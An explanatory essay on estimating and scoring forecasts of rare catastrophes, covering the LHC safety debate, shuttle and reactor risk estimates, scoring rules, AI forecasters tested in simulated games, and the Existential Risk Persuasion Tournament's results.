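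The argument that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was safe changed several times before the machine started up in 2008. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. A pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it the next year, and CERN commissioned another study.

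The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that study in 2008, and it did not rely on evaporation alone. They argued that black holes that did not evaporate should at least keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would show that they were harmless. If black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense. Astronomers can see that such stars have lasted much longer than their destruction would have taken.

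If each of these three arguments had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the same two physicists made all three, using some of the same physics. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a mistake that undermined them all would raise that chance to about 1 in 100,000, however good each argument looked separately.

Checks are also less independent than they look. One of the LHC's magnets exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews also missed the error. Johnson points out that all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division, and that one of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson sees this as a sign of bias, though a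 physicist who sincerely found the cosmic-ray argument decisive might say the same. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger, that a "blue team" assess it objectively, and that each criticise the other's work.

### Can the correction be applied to everything?

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, and Mangano objected furiously. According to *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, in the magazine Reason, Mangano complained that he could apply the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw to everything. Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that put humanity's existence at risk, but he could not think of another example when the reporter asked for one.

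Mangano is right that any argument may be flawed, but correcting for this matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth worrying about. Ord and colleagues answer the suggestion that people could never safely drop a pencil. They say nobody can describe how dropping it would destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. That answer would not apply to the LHC, because physicists had described ways it might cause a disaster.

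P(X|not A) is a more serious weakness, because nobody knows how to estimate it. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, lowering P(X|not A) from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million lowers the total probability from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in a billion. Reason magazine ran a headline implying a 1-in-1,000 chance of doomsday, but that was Ord's figure for the chance of a flaw in the theory. The magazine's correction gave his estimate of the chance of disaster as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

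Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. The Earth then had 6.5 billion people, so limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a probability of disaster below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument.

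Whether it is too bold depends on what "not A" means. If a mistake invalidated the calculation about white dwarfs, the case for evaporation would remain, and disaster would still be very unlikely. If "not A" means that every argument has failed, 0.15% is much harder to defend, but then the chance of "not A" should be lower. The formula shows that a reported one in a billion is not a reliable estimate of the risk, but using it to calculate a replacement takes a lot of guesswork.

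A very small number can also be the probability of something other than the catastrophe. At the same conference, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^−40. Johnson explains in a footnote that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The figure is valid only if the physics of white dwarfs is right, and it does not include the chance that it is wrong.

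Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, thought that some fears deserved far less attention than others. In a 2008 blog post, *It is hard not to write satire*, he discussed a claim made in court that the LHC's liquid helium coolant might explode. He counted about seven independent arguments against it. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all of them would fail was 10^−21. By the paper's reasoning, this figure is far too low, because the seven arguments are much more likely than that to share a mistake.

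Sandberg argues more usefully that a scenario should start with a very low probability if it is incoherent or has nothing to support it. Some physical theories that nobody has ruled out allow a collider to produce black holes, whereas nothing suggests that it might produce killer tomatoes. This answers much of Mangano's complaint, because P(X|not A) can be extremely small for unsupported scenarios. But Sandberg admits that this leaves a large, vague set of barely possible dangers, with no rational way to tell which ones are safe to ignore.

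### Space Shuttles and nuclear reactors

Nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion against experience, but accidents have tested some less extreme ones. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' figure and 22% by the engineers'.

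A count of past failures would have shown that the managers' figure was implausible. Feynman reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. He thought that care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew.

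Officials also took successful flights as proof of safety. The design allowed for no erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier missions, in one case through a third of their radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three. They predicted the erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data, and Feynman warned that "careful attention must be given to uncertainties in the model".

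*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk of earlier shuttle flights using what NASA had learned over thirty years. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes. The recalculated risk of the first flight was 1 in 12, whereas earlier forecasts had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). If the risk stayed at 1 in 12, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 safe flights before Challenger, so it was lucky. The 1 in 12 estimate may be somewhat too high, though, because analysts calculated it knowing which parts had failed.

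For nuclear reactors, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the probabilities. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such estimates with the accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and had eight core-damage accidents, counting three at Fukushima, or one every 1,906 reactor-years. Westinghouse had calculated about one every two million reactor-years for its AP1000 design.

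| Estimate | Predicted rate | Experience | Ratio of actual to predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle loss, NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 flights | about 1,500 |
| Shuttle loss, engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 flights | about 1.5 |
| Core melt, US Reactor Safety Study (1975) | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 3 in about 15,000 | about 4 |
| Core damage, AP1000 | 1 in 2 million reactor-years | 8 in 15,247, other designs | about 1,000 |

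The accidents happened at older kinds of reactor, so the AP1000 comparison is not a direct test. Raju allowed for safety to improve exponentially over time and still found it virtually impossible to reconcile the companies' figures with the record. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimated one core melt every 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. These findings are good evidence against the method, but they do not give the true risk of a new design.

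The Reactor Safety Study is a fairer test, though it covered only American reactors. It predicted one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years. If that rate had applied worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three that occurred to causes the study left out. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl in 1986, they took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered.

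Engineers can also understate risk by treating failures as independent. Fukushima had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, twelve would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years, by Raju's deliberately naive calculation. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled twelve. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that standard calculations cannot account for this kind of dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that threaten it, and therefore understate the risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found large underestimates.

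Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin based on experience. For a new system that uses unfamiliar technology and is under heavy pressure to meet deadlines and budgets, they would add about four times the calculated risk, so an estimate of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. They would add nothing after about 125 flights or other uses of a system whose failure rate has levelled off. The fourfold addition raises an estimate of one in a billion to only 1 in 200 million, far below the one in a million that Ord and colleagues reached in their example. We can't tell from the engineering record which is closer to the truth, because it contains no well-tested estimates that low. The lowest predictions in the table missed by the most, as the flawed-argument formula would suggest, but the managers' figure was not a serious calculation.

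In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) uses the Challenger disaster to argue that people who dismiss extinction risk from AI should allow for being wrong. He suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Someone who is 99% sure that AI is safe, and gives disaster a 1% chance if they are wrong, is accepting a risk of 1 in 10,000. Arguments that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may also be flawed, and allowing for that lowers the estimated risk.

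### Risks that nobody has foreseen

A list of hazards can also understate the total risk by leaving some out. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and estimated a 1 in 6 chance of one within a hundred years. He included a separate figure of 1 in 30 for human-made causes that nobody has foreseen. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, compares that figure with his others.

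| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made causes | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made causes, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

Unforeseen causes therefore make up about a fifth of the total risk and are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

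One reason to include a figure for unforeseen causes is that leaving them out would mean assuming that the list of known threats is complete. People discovered many of those threats only in the last hundred years. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he saw no particular sign that the discoveries were running out, though nobody had plotted them over time to check. Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from undiscovered natural hazards is limited, but it is not evidence about technologies that do not yet exist.

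Engineering experience also supports an allowance for overlooked risks. In the systems that Benjamin and colleagues studied, these ranged from roughly equal to the known risks to about ten times as large. Ord's allowance is only about a quarter of the risk he assigns to everything else. But the comparison is loose, because rocket engineers could count failures and find their causes, while Ord's figures for the known risks are largely judgements.

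None of this justifies 1 in 30 over, say, 1 in 300. Nobody can calculate a base rate for unforeseen existential catastrophes or describe how they would happen. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen causes means a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know even the right order of magnitude, and that doubt is well founded when nobody has described any of the catastrophes in the category. The figure is a reason to keep some resources for dangers not on the list, but it cannot identify them.

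## How can a forecast of a rare event be scored?

Nobody alive today is likely to find out whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen causes was a good one. Even a forecast for next year is hard to check if the event is rare. If a forecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, the true chance could have been 0.01% or 20%. Forecasters need to be scored on many questions because a single outcome reveals so little.

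### Two scoring rules

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − x)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if nothing happens and about 0.98 if the event occurs. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen:

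Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better here too. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score if they state what they believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast does not affect the second term, so the forecaster does best by setting f equal to p.

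The two rules treat small probabilities very differently. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which good forecasts on other questions can offset. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for extreme risks partly for this reason. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in probabilities near zero. Forecasting 5% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens the expected score about as much as forecasting 55% when it is 50%, although the first forecast is fifty times too high.

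Some researchers would penalise forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate and would damage their credibility. They would rather have forecasters report honestly and let policymakers decide how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm.

### How many questions are enough?

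Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% on every question. One forecaster always correctly says 1%, and another always says 0.1%. Over 100 independent questions, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none happens, the worse forecaster gets the better score under both rules, because his forecasts were closer to zero.

Calculating how many questions it would take to tell the two forecasters apart starts with their scores on a single question. The last column of the table shows the better forecaster's lead.

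| Score and outcome | Says 1% | Says 0.1% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.000100 | 0.000001 | −0.000099 |
| Brier, event | 0.980100 | 0.998001 | +0.017901 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.01005 | 0.00100 | −0.00905 |
| Logarithmic, event | 4.60517 | 6.90776 | +2.30259 |

The average lead per question weights each outcome by its probability:

Brier: 0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

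Logarithmic: 0.01 × 2.30259 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.01407

The lead varies a great deal around this average. It can take only two values, so its standard deviation is the distance between them multiplied by √(0.01 × 0.99), which is about 0.0995:

Brier: 0.018 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.00179

Logarithmic: 2.3116 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.230

Over n questions the expected total lead grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only with √n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average lead)²:

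Brier: (2 × 0.00179 ÷ 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000

Logarithmic: (2 × 0.230 ÷ 0.01407)² ≈ 1,100

Even then, the worse forecaster would be ahead in one or two of every hundred such contests. The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because the better forecaster scores higher on it whenever events occur on more than 0.39% of questions, while the Brier score requires more than 0.55%, halfway between the two forecasts.

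A panel that forecast fifty independent hazards every year, each with a true chance of 1%, would need about 22 years to reach 1,100 questions and 40 years to reach 2,000. Smaller errors take more questions to detect. If a forecaster says 0.5% when the true chance is 1%, detecting the error takes about 5,100 questions with the logarithmic score. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 0.01%, it takes about 11,000. Real catastrophes tend to cluster, which would raise all these numbers.

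### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Few people score a thousand forecasts; they are more likely to wait for a disaster and then ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues (2017) called the result the forecaster's dilemma. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasts attract unusual attention only after an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19. People who always predict calamity then look more accurate than skilled forecasters.

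Suppose a third forecaster says 99% on each of the 100 questions and one disaster occurs. On the question about that disaster, her Brier score is 0.0001, while the forecaster who correctly said 1% scores 0.98. Over all 100 questions, her total is about 97 and his is about 1.

The bias also gives honest forecasters a reason to change what they say. If a disaster counts w times as much as a quiet outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the best expected score, under either rule, by reporting

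wp / (wp + 1 − p)

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it loses this property if the outcome determines how much the score counts. For example, if a forecaster believes a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the forecast counts 100 times as much if it does, the best expected score comes from reporting about 50%. The remedy is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and to count all of them.

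### Events that can happen at any time

Hoga and Lehmann studied a related distortion that comes from impatience. A question about whether a volcano will erupt within twenty years could resolve "yes" tomorrow, but it can resolve "no" only after the twenty years have passed. A forecaster who is rewarded as soon as the answer is known, and who prefers earlier rewards, will care more about her score in the case where the volcano erupts. She therefore has a reason to report too high a probability.

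Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a volcano will erupt within twenty years at 1%, spread evenly over the period, and discounts future rewards at 5% a year. A reward paid at an eruption is then worth, on average, about 1.7 times as much to her as one paid after twenty quiet years, so her best report under the formula for the forecaster's dilemma is 1.7%. If the question asked whether the volcano would stay quiet, she would have the same reason to report too low a probability.

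Because Metaculus awards points soon after an outcome is known, Hoga and Lehmann could look for the effect in real forecasts. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 were answered on a fixed date, as with elections, and another 798 could be answered early only if the answer was "yes". When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions but only 17.1% on those that could be answered early.

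Different people might have answered the two kinds of question, and the topics differed. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on open-date questions. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts on the two kinds of question and weighted the forecasts to balance the topics. The gap remained. Events that happened 70% of the time received average forecasts of about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if it was open.

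It is less certain that impatience is the cause. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, and few people discount reputation points heavily over four months. Forecasters may instead expect things to change faster than they do. Hoga and Lehmann reply that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to explain why the bias reversed in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who overestimate change would also underestimate the probability of things staying the same.

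The effect also seems to fade for rare events. Hoga and Lehmann fitted straight lines to their data, and on those lines events that happen 1% of the time receive forecasts of 5% or 6% whether or not the date is fixed. Straight lines are unreliable so close to zero, and they suspect that a general tendency to overestimate small probabilities is hiding the effect there. So far, their data give good evidence of a distortion in the middle of the probability scale but very little evidence about catastrophes.

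They consider four remedies, each with a drawback:

- Organisers could increase later rewards to offset impatience, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate.
- They could withhold all scores until a fixed date, which Hoga and Lehmann prefer for most purposes. If the date is far away, though, forecasters may stop caring about the score, and a public prediction that comes true early will still earn its author praise.
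- They could offer no rewards, but forecasters would then have less reason to be careful, and would still care about their reputations.
- They could correct the forecasts afterwards, if they knew exactly how much people had exaggerated.

### Scoring without waiting

Karger and colleagues wanted to score forecasts of events that are decades away or that people hope to prevent. Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can score a 25-year forecast about engineered pandemics within days, because they only have to compare it with the other team's median.

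Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may coordinate on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same answer by doing it themselves, their best strategy is to do it too.

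A real tournament has to create those conditions. Karger and colleagues would therefore recruit people who value their reputation for accuracy, keep team members anonymous and make the teams large. Large teams give forecasters a reason to use obscure information, because someone on the other team will probably find it too. If each of fifty people on that team has a 10% chance of finding a little-known article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

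In a 2021 working paper, Karger and three co-authors found that people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events directly. That evidence comes from short-range questions, whose outcomes could be checked. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. British pandemic planning illustrates this danger. Experts across the Western world expected the next pandemic to be influenza, so a forecaster in 2019 who was asked to predict another team's view would have scored well by predicting influenza.

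Another approach is to score forecasts of short-run indicators, events within a few years that might show whether a distant catastrophe is becoming more likely. These forecasts can be checked against what happens, but someone has to choose the indicators, and nobody knows how quickly the connection between an indicator and the catastrophe weakens over time. More informative indicators also tend to be less likely to occur. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but Karger and colleagues, for illustration, put its probability below 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk.

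To choose better indicators, they propose arranging questions in a tree that runs from near events to the final catastrophe. Forecasters estimate the chance of the catastrophe X if an earlier event A happens, and again if it does not. The organisers then calculate an "evidence ratio":

|average of P(X given A) − average of P(X given not A)| ÷ average spread of forecasts within each branch

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose forecasters give X an average chance of 12% if A happens and 4% if it does not, and their estimates typically vary by 4 percentage points in each case. The ratio is then 8/4, or 2. For an irrelevant event, such as a baseball result, the ratio is close to zero. A high ratio means forecasters agree A would be informative, but they could all be wrong.

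Karger and colleagues would use the same approach to compare policies, by having teams predict each other's estimates of how much each measure would reduce a risk. The approach is least well founded here, because nobody can observe the world both with and without a policy. They suggest that their methods together might cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5.7%, compared with 8% under ordinary expert advice, but they call these figures guesswork. Karger and Tetlock later helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but its questions about improbable long-run events have not yet been settled either.

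### Worlds that can be replayed

Karger and colleagues also proposed simulated worlds in which forecasters could practise estimating probabilities below 1%. Karger later helped build a similar test for AI models, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers run a simulation to a certain point, save it and write a text report of its state. AI models read the report and forecast what will happen next. The researchers then replay the simulation 1,000 times from the saved point with different random numbers, and count how often each event occurs.

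Replaying a question many times largely solves the sample-size problem. A thousand replays provide about enough outcomes to tell a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues can also compare each forecast directly with the measured probability, instead of waiting to score it against a single outcome.

For rare events, one study used Micropolis, a free version of the original *SimCity*. It ran 15 cities without a mayor and saved each one after 20 and 30 game years. For each of the 30 saves, the study had 25 yes-or-no questions, each over periods of 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years, for a total of 3,000. Some were about population or pollution, and others were about earthquakes, floods, plane crashes, nuclear meltdowns or a monster attack. For 940 of the questions, the event occurred in at least one replay of the saved city but in no more than 5% of them.

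All 24 models overestimated these 940 probabilities. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. More capable models tended to overestimate less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between a model's average forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks.

Lee and colleagues scored rare events in "excess bits". This is how much worse a forecast f does on the logarithmic score, on average, than the true probability q would do:

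q · log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) · log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

If q is 1.5%, the penalty is 0.025 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.42 bits for a forecast of 30%. The questions also included 300 about rare events in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions | 940 | 300 |
| True average probability | 1.5% | 2% |
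| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Best model's score, in bits | 0.048 | 0.151 |
| Always saying 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Base rate from other cities or games | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

No model in either game did as well as always saying 5%. That comparison is unfair to the models because whoever chose 5% already knew that every question in the set had a true probability of 5% or less. The base rate is a fairer standard because it is the average frequency of the same kind of event in the other cities or games, and doesn't depend on how likely the event is in the one being forecast.

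### Did the models really overestimate?

Because the researchers selected the rare-event questions by their true probabilities, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have appeared to overestimate. Suppose two cities look the same in the text reports, but the chance of a flood is 1% in one and 9% in the other. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 5% for both. If the researchers then keep only the question with the 1% chance, she seems to have overestimated by a factor of five. For the same reason, the FreeCiv base rates averaged 17% on the rare-event questions, even though they have no upward bias.

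The result is therefore weaker evidence of a bias towards alarm than it first appears. In FreeCiv the main problem was that the models discriminated poorly between likely and unlikely events. They gave an average of 21% to events with a true probability of about 2%, but only 31% to events whose true probability averaged 50%. They also gave low probabilities to events that were almost certain. The nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were those that gave low forecasts to everything, which worsened their scores on the other questions. A test made up only of rare events rewards forecasters who always give low probabilities, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma.

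The Micropolis results are more encouraging. Two-thirds of the models beat the base rate, which has the same handicap there. The best model, GPT-5.5, had less than half the base rate's excess. The link with general ability also holds when all 3,000 questions are scored together, so it does not depend on how the rare-event questions were selected.

The models made the opposite mistake when they forecast amounts, setting their upper estimates too low. In FreeCiv, they gave ranges for quantities such as population or the number of captured cities. The true figure should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time, but it did so 56% of the time in forecasts made 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real measles cases in American states between 1928 and the early 1960s, where the number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile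 82% of the time at twenty weeks ahead. This could be the more dangerous error for catastrophes with heavy tails, because a planner could expect an epidemic but prepare for one far smaller than the one that occurs.

### From games to the world

The models might have done better with more reasoning. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest available reasoning setting wherever they could control it, and four of the models offered no control. In a small check, the researchers tested seven models at the next setting up on 200 FreeCiv questions. Five improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The check included no rare events, so it does not show whether more reasoning would reduce the overestimates.

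How Lee and colleagues asked the questions also affects the size of the bias. In Micropolis they asked fifty questions in one prompt and told the model that it was an expert superforecaster and would receive a Brier score, but they scored the rare events with the logarithmic score. An honest forecaster would give the same answers under either rule, but the Brier score gives a forecaster little reason to work out whether a chance is 1% or 4%. They did not test whether naming the logarithmic score in the prompt would change the forecasts.

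Some of the error was also unavoidable, because the true probabilities depend on the complete saved state of the game, which the models were not given. In a third simulation, of an epidemic among 5,000 people, better forecasts were clearly possible, since a textbook epidemic equation that used only numbers from the report beat 17 of the 24 models. The researchers could also replay the same epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, a comparison that nobody can make when judging a real policy.

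A thousand replays are too few to measure very small probabilities. The event never occurred in the replays for 826 of the Micropolis questions, but its true chance could still have been as high as about 0.3%. A million ten-year replays of one city would measure a chance of 1 in 100,000 fairly well, and would take about 30 hours on a single processor core.

A more serious limitation is that programmers wrote the rules for every disaster in these games, and the models may have learned some of those rules in training. The models' rankings in the games correlate strongly with their rankings on two leaderboards for real-world forecasting (0.90 and 0.86), but only weakly with those on a third (0.37). General ability could explain much of this agreement, because after adjusting for it, none of the three correlations is clearly different from zero. Lee and colleagues suggest using simulated worlds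 to train AI forecasters on rare events, but they have not yet tested whether such training improves real-world forecasts.

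## How well do experts and skilled forecasters judge catastrophic risks?

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

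Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and read another team's arguments. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030 and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a threshold that neither world war met. Extinction included any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. They come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, and from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in those fields.

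| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction. For other natural causes, such as asteroids, their figures were 0.05% and 0.0043%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers asked about engineered pathogens in separate surveys because they worried that discussing these pathogens could spread dangerous information. Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%.

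Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but their estimates differed by similar factors for AI (eight) and nuclear extinction (seven). The biorisk experts put extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, but only seven of them completed that survey.

Ord and the superforecasters also rank the hazards differently. Ord thought engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, and Ord's period is slightly longer, but these differences can hardly explain a reversal of this size. Whether a planner put engineered pandemics or nuclear war first would therefore depend on whose estimates they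 used.

The experts were not representative of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. People who already think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to spend months discussing it, so the experts' median estimates may be higher than those from a survey of everyone in their fields.

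### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade one another. Very few changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The dispute over AI was partly about whether very advanced systems would arrive this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must have been about what such systems would do. Sceptics argued that it would be hard to kill people in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to try. Others replied that AI might use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to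 succeed only once.

The teams could not agree on a base rate for nuclear catastrophe. Most forecasters who used one said it was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years, and some left out the Second World War as exceptional. One team found that the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Teams also disagreed about how much weight to give to near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide "nuclear winter". The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that disagreement about nuclear winter explains much of the gap between the groups, since their forecasts differed by a factor of two on catastrophe but seven on extinction.

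Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

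In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants gave more ordinary reasons why people didn't change their minds. They said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, both groups had been forecasting for months and had lost energy. They debated in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and a reply could take more than a week. Tired people may fail to change their minds without being biased, so the tournament is only weak evidence that experts and superforecasters cannot persuade each other.

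In a later study, forecasters moved much closer together on biological risk after seeing one another's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial, run in 2025, tested whether access to AI language models helped novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. Some forecasters may simply have moved towards the group. But participants in the tournament could also see one another's forecasts and hardly moved, which suggests that the new experimental evidence mattered.

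### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the difference between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

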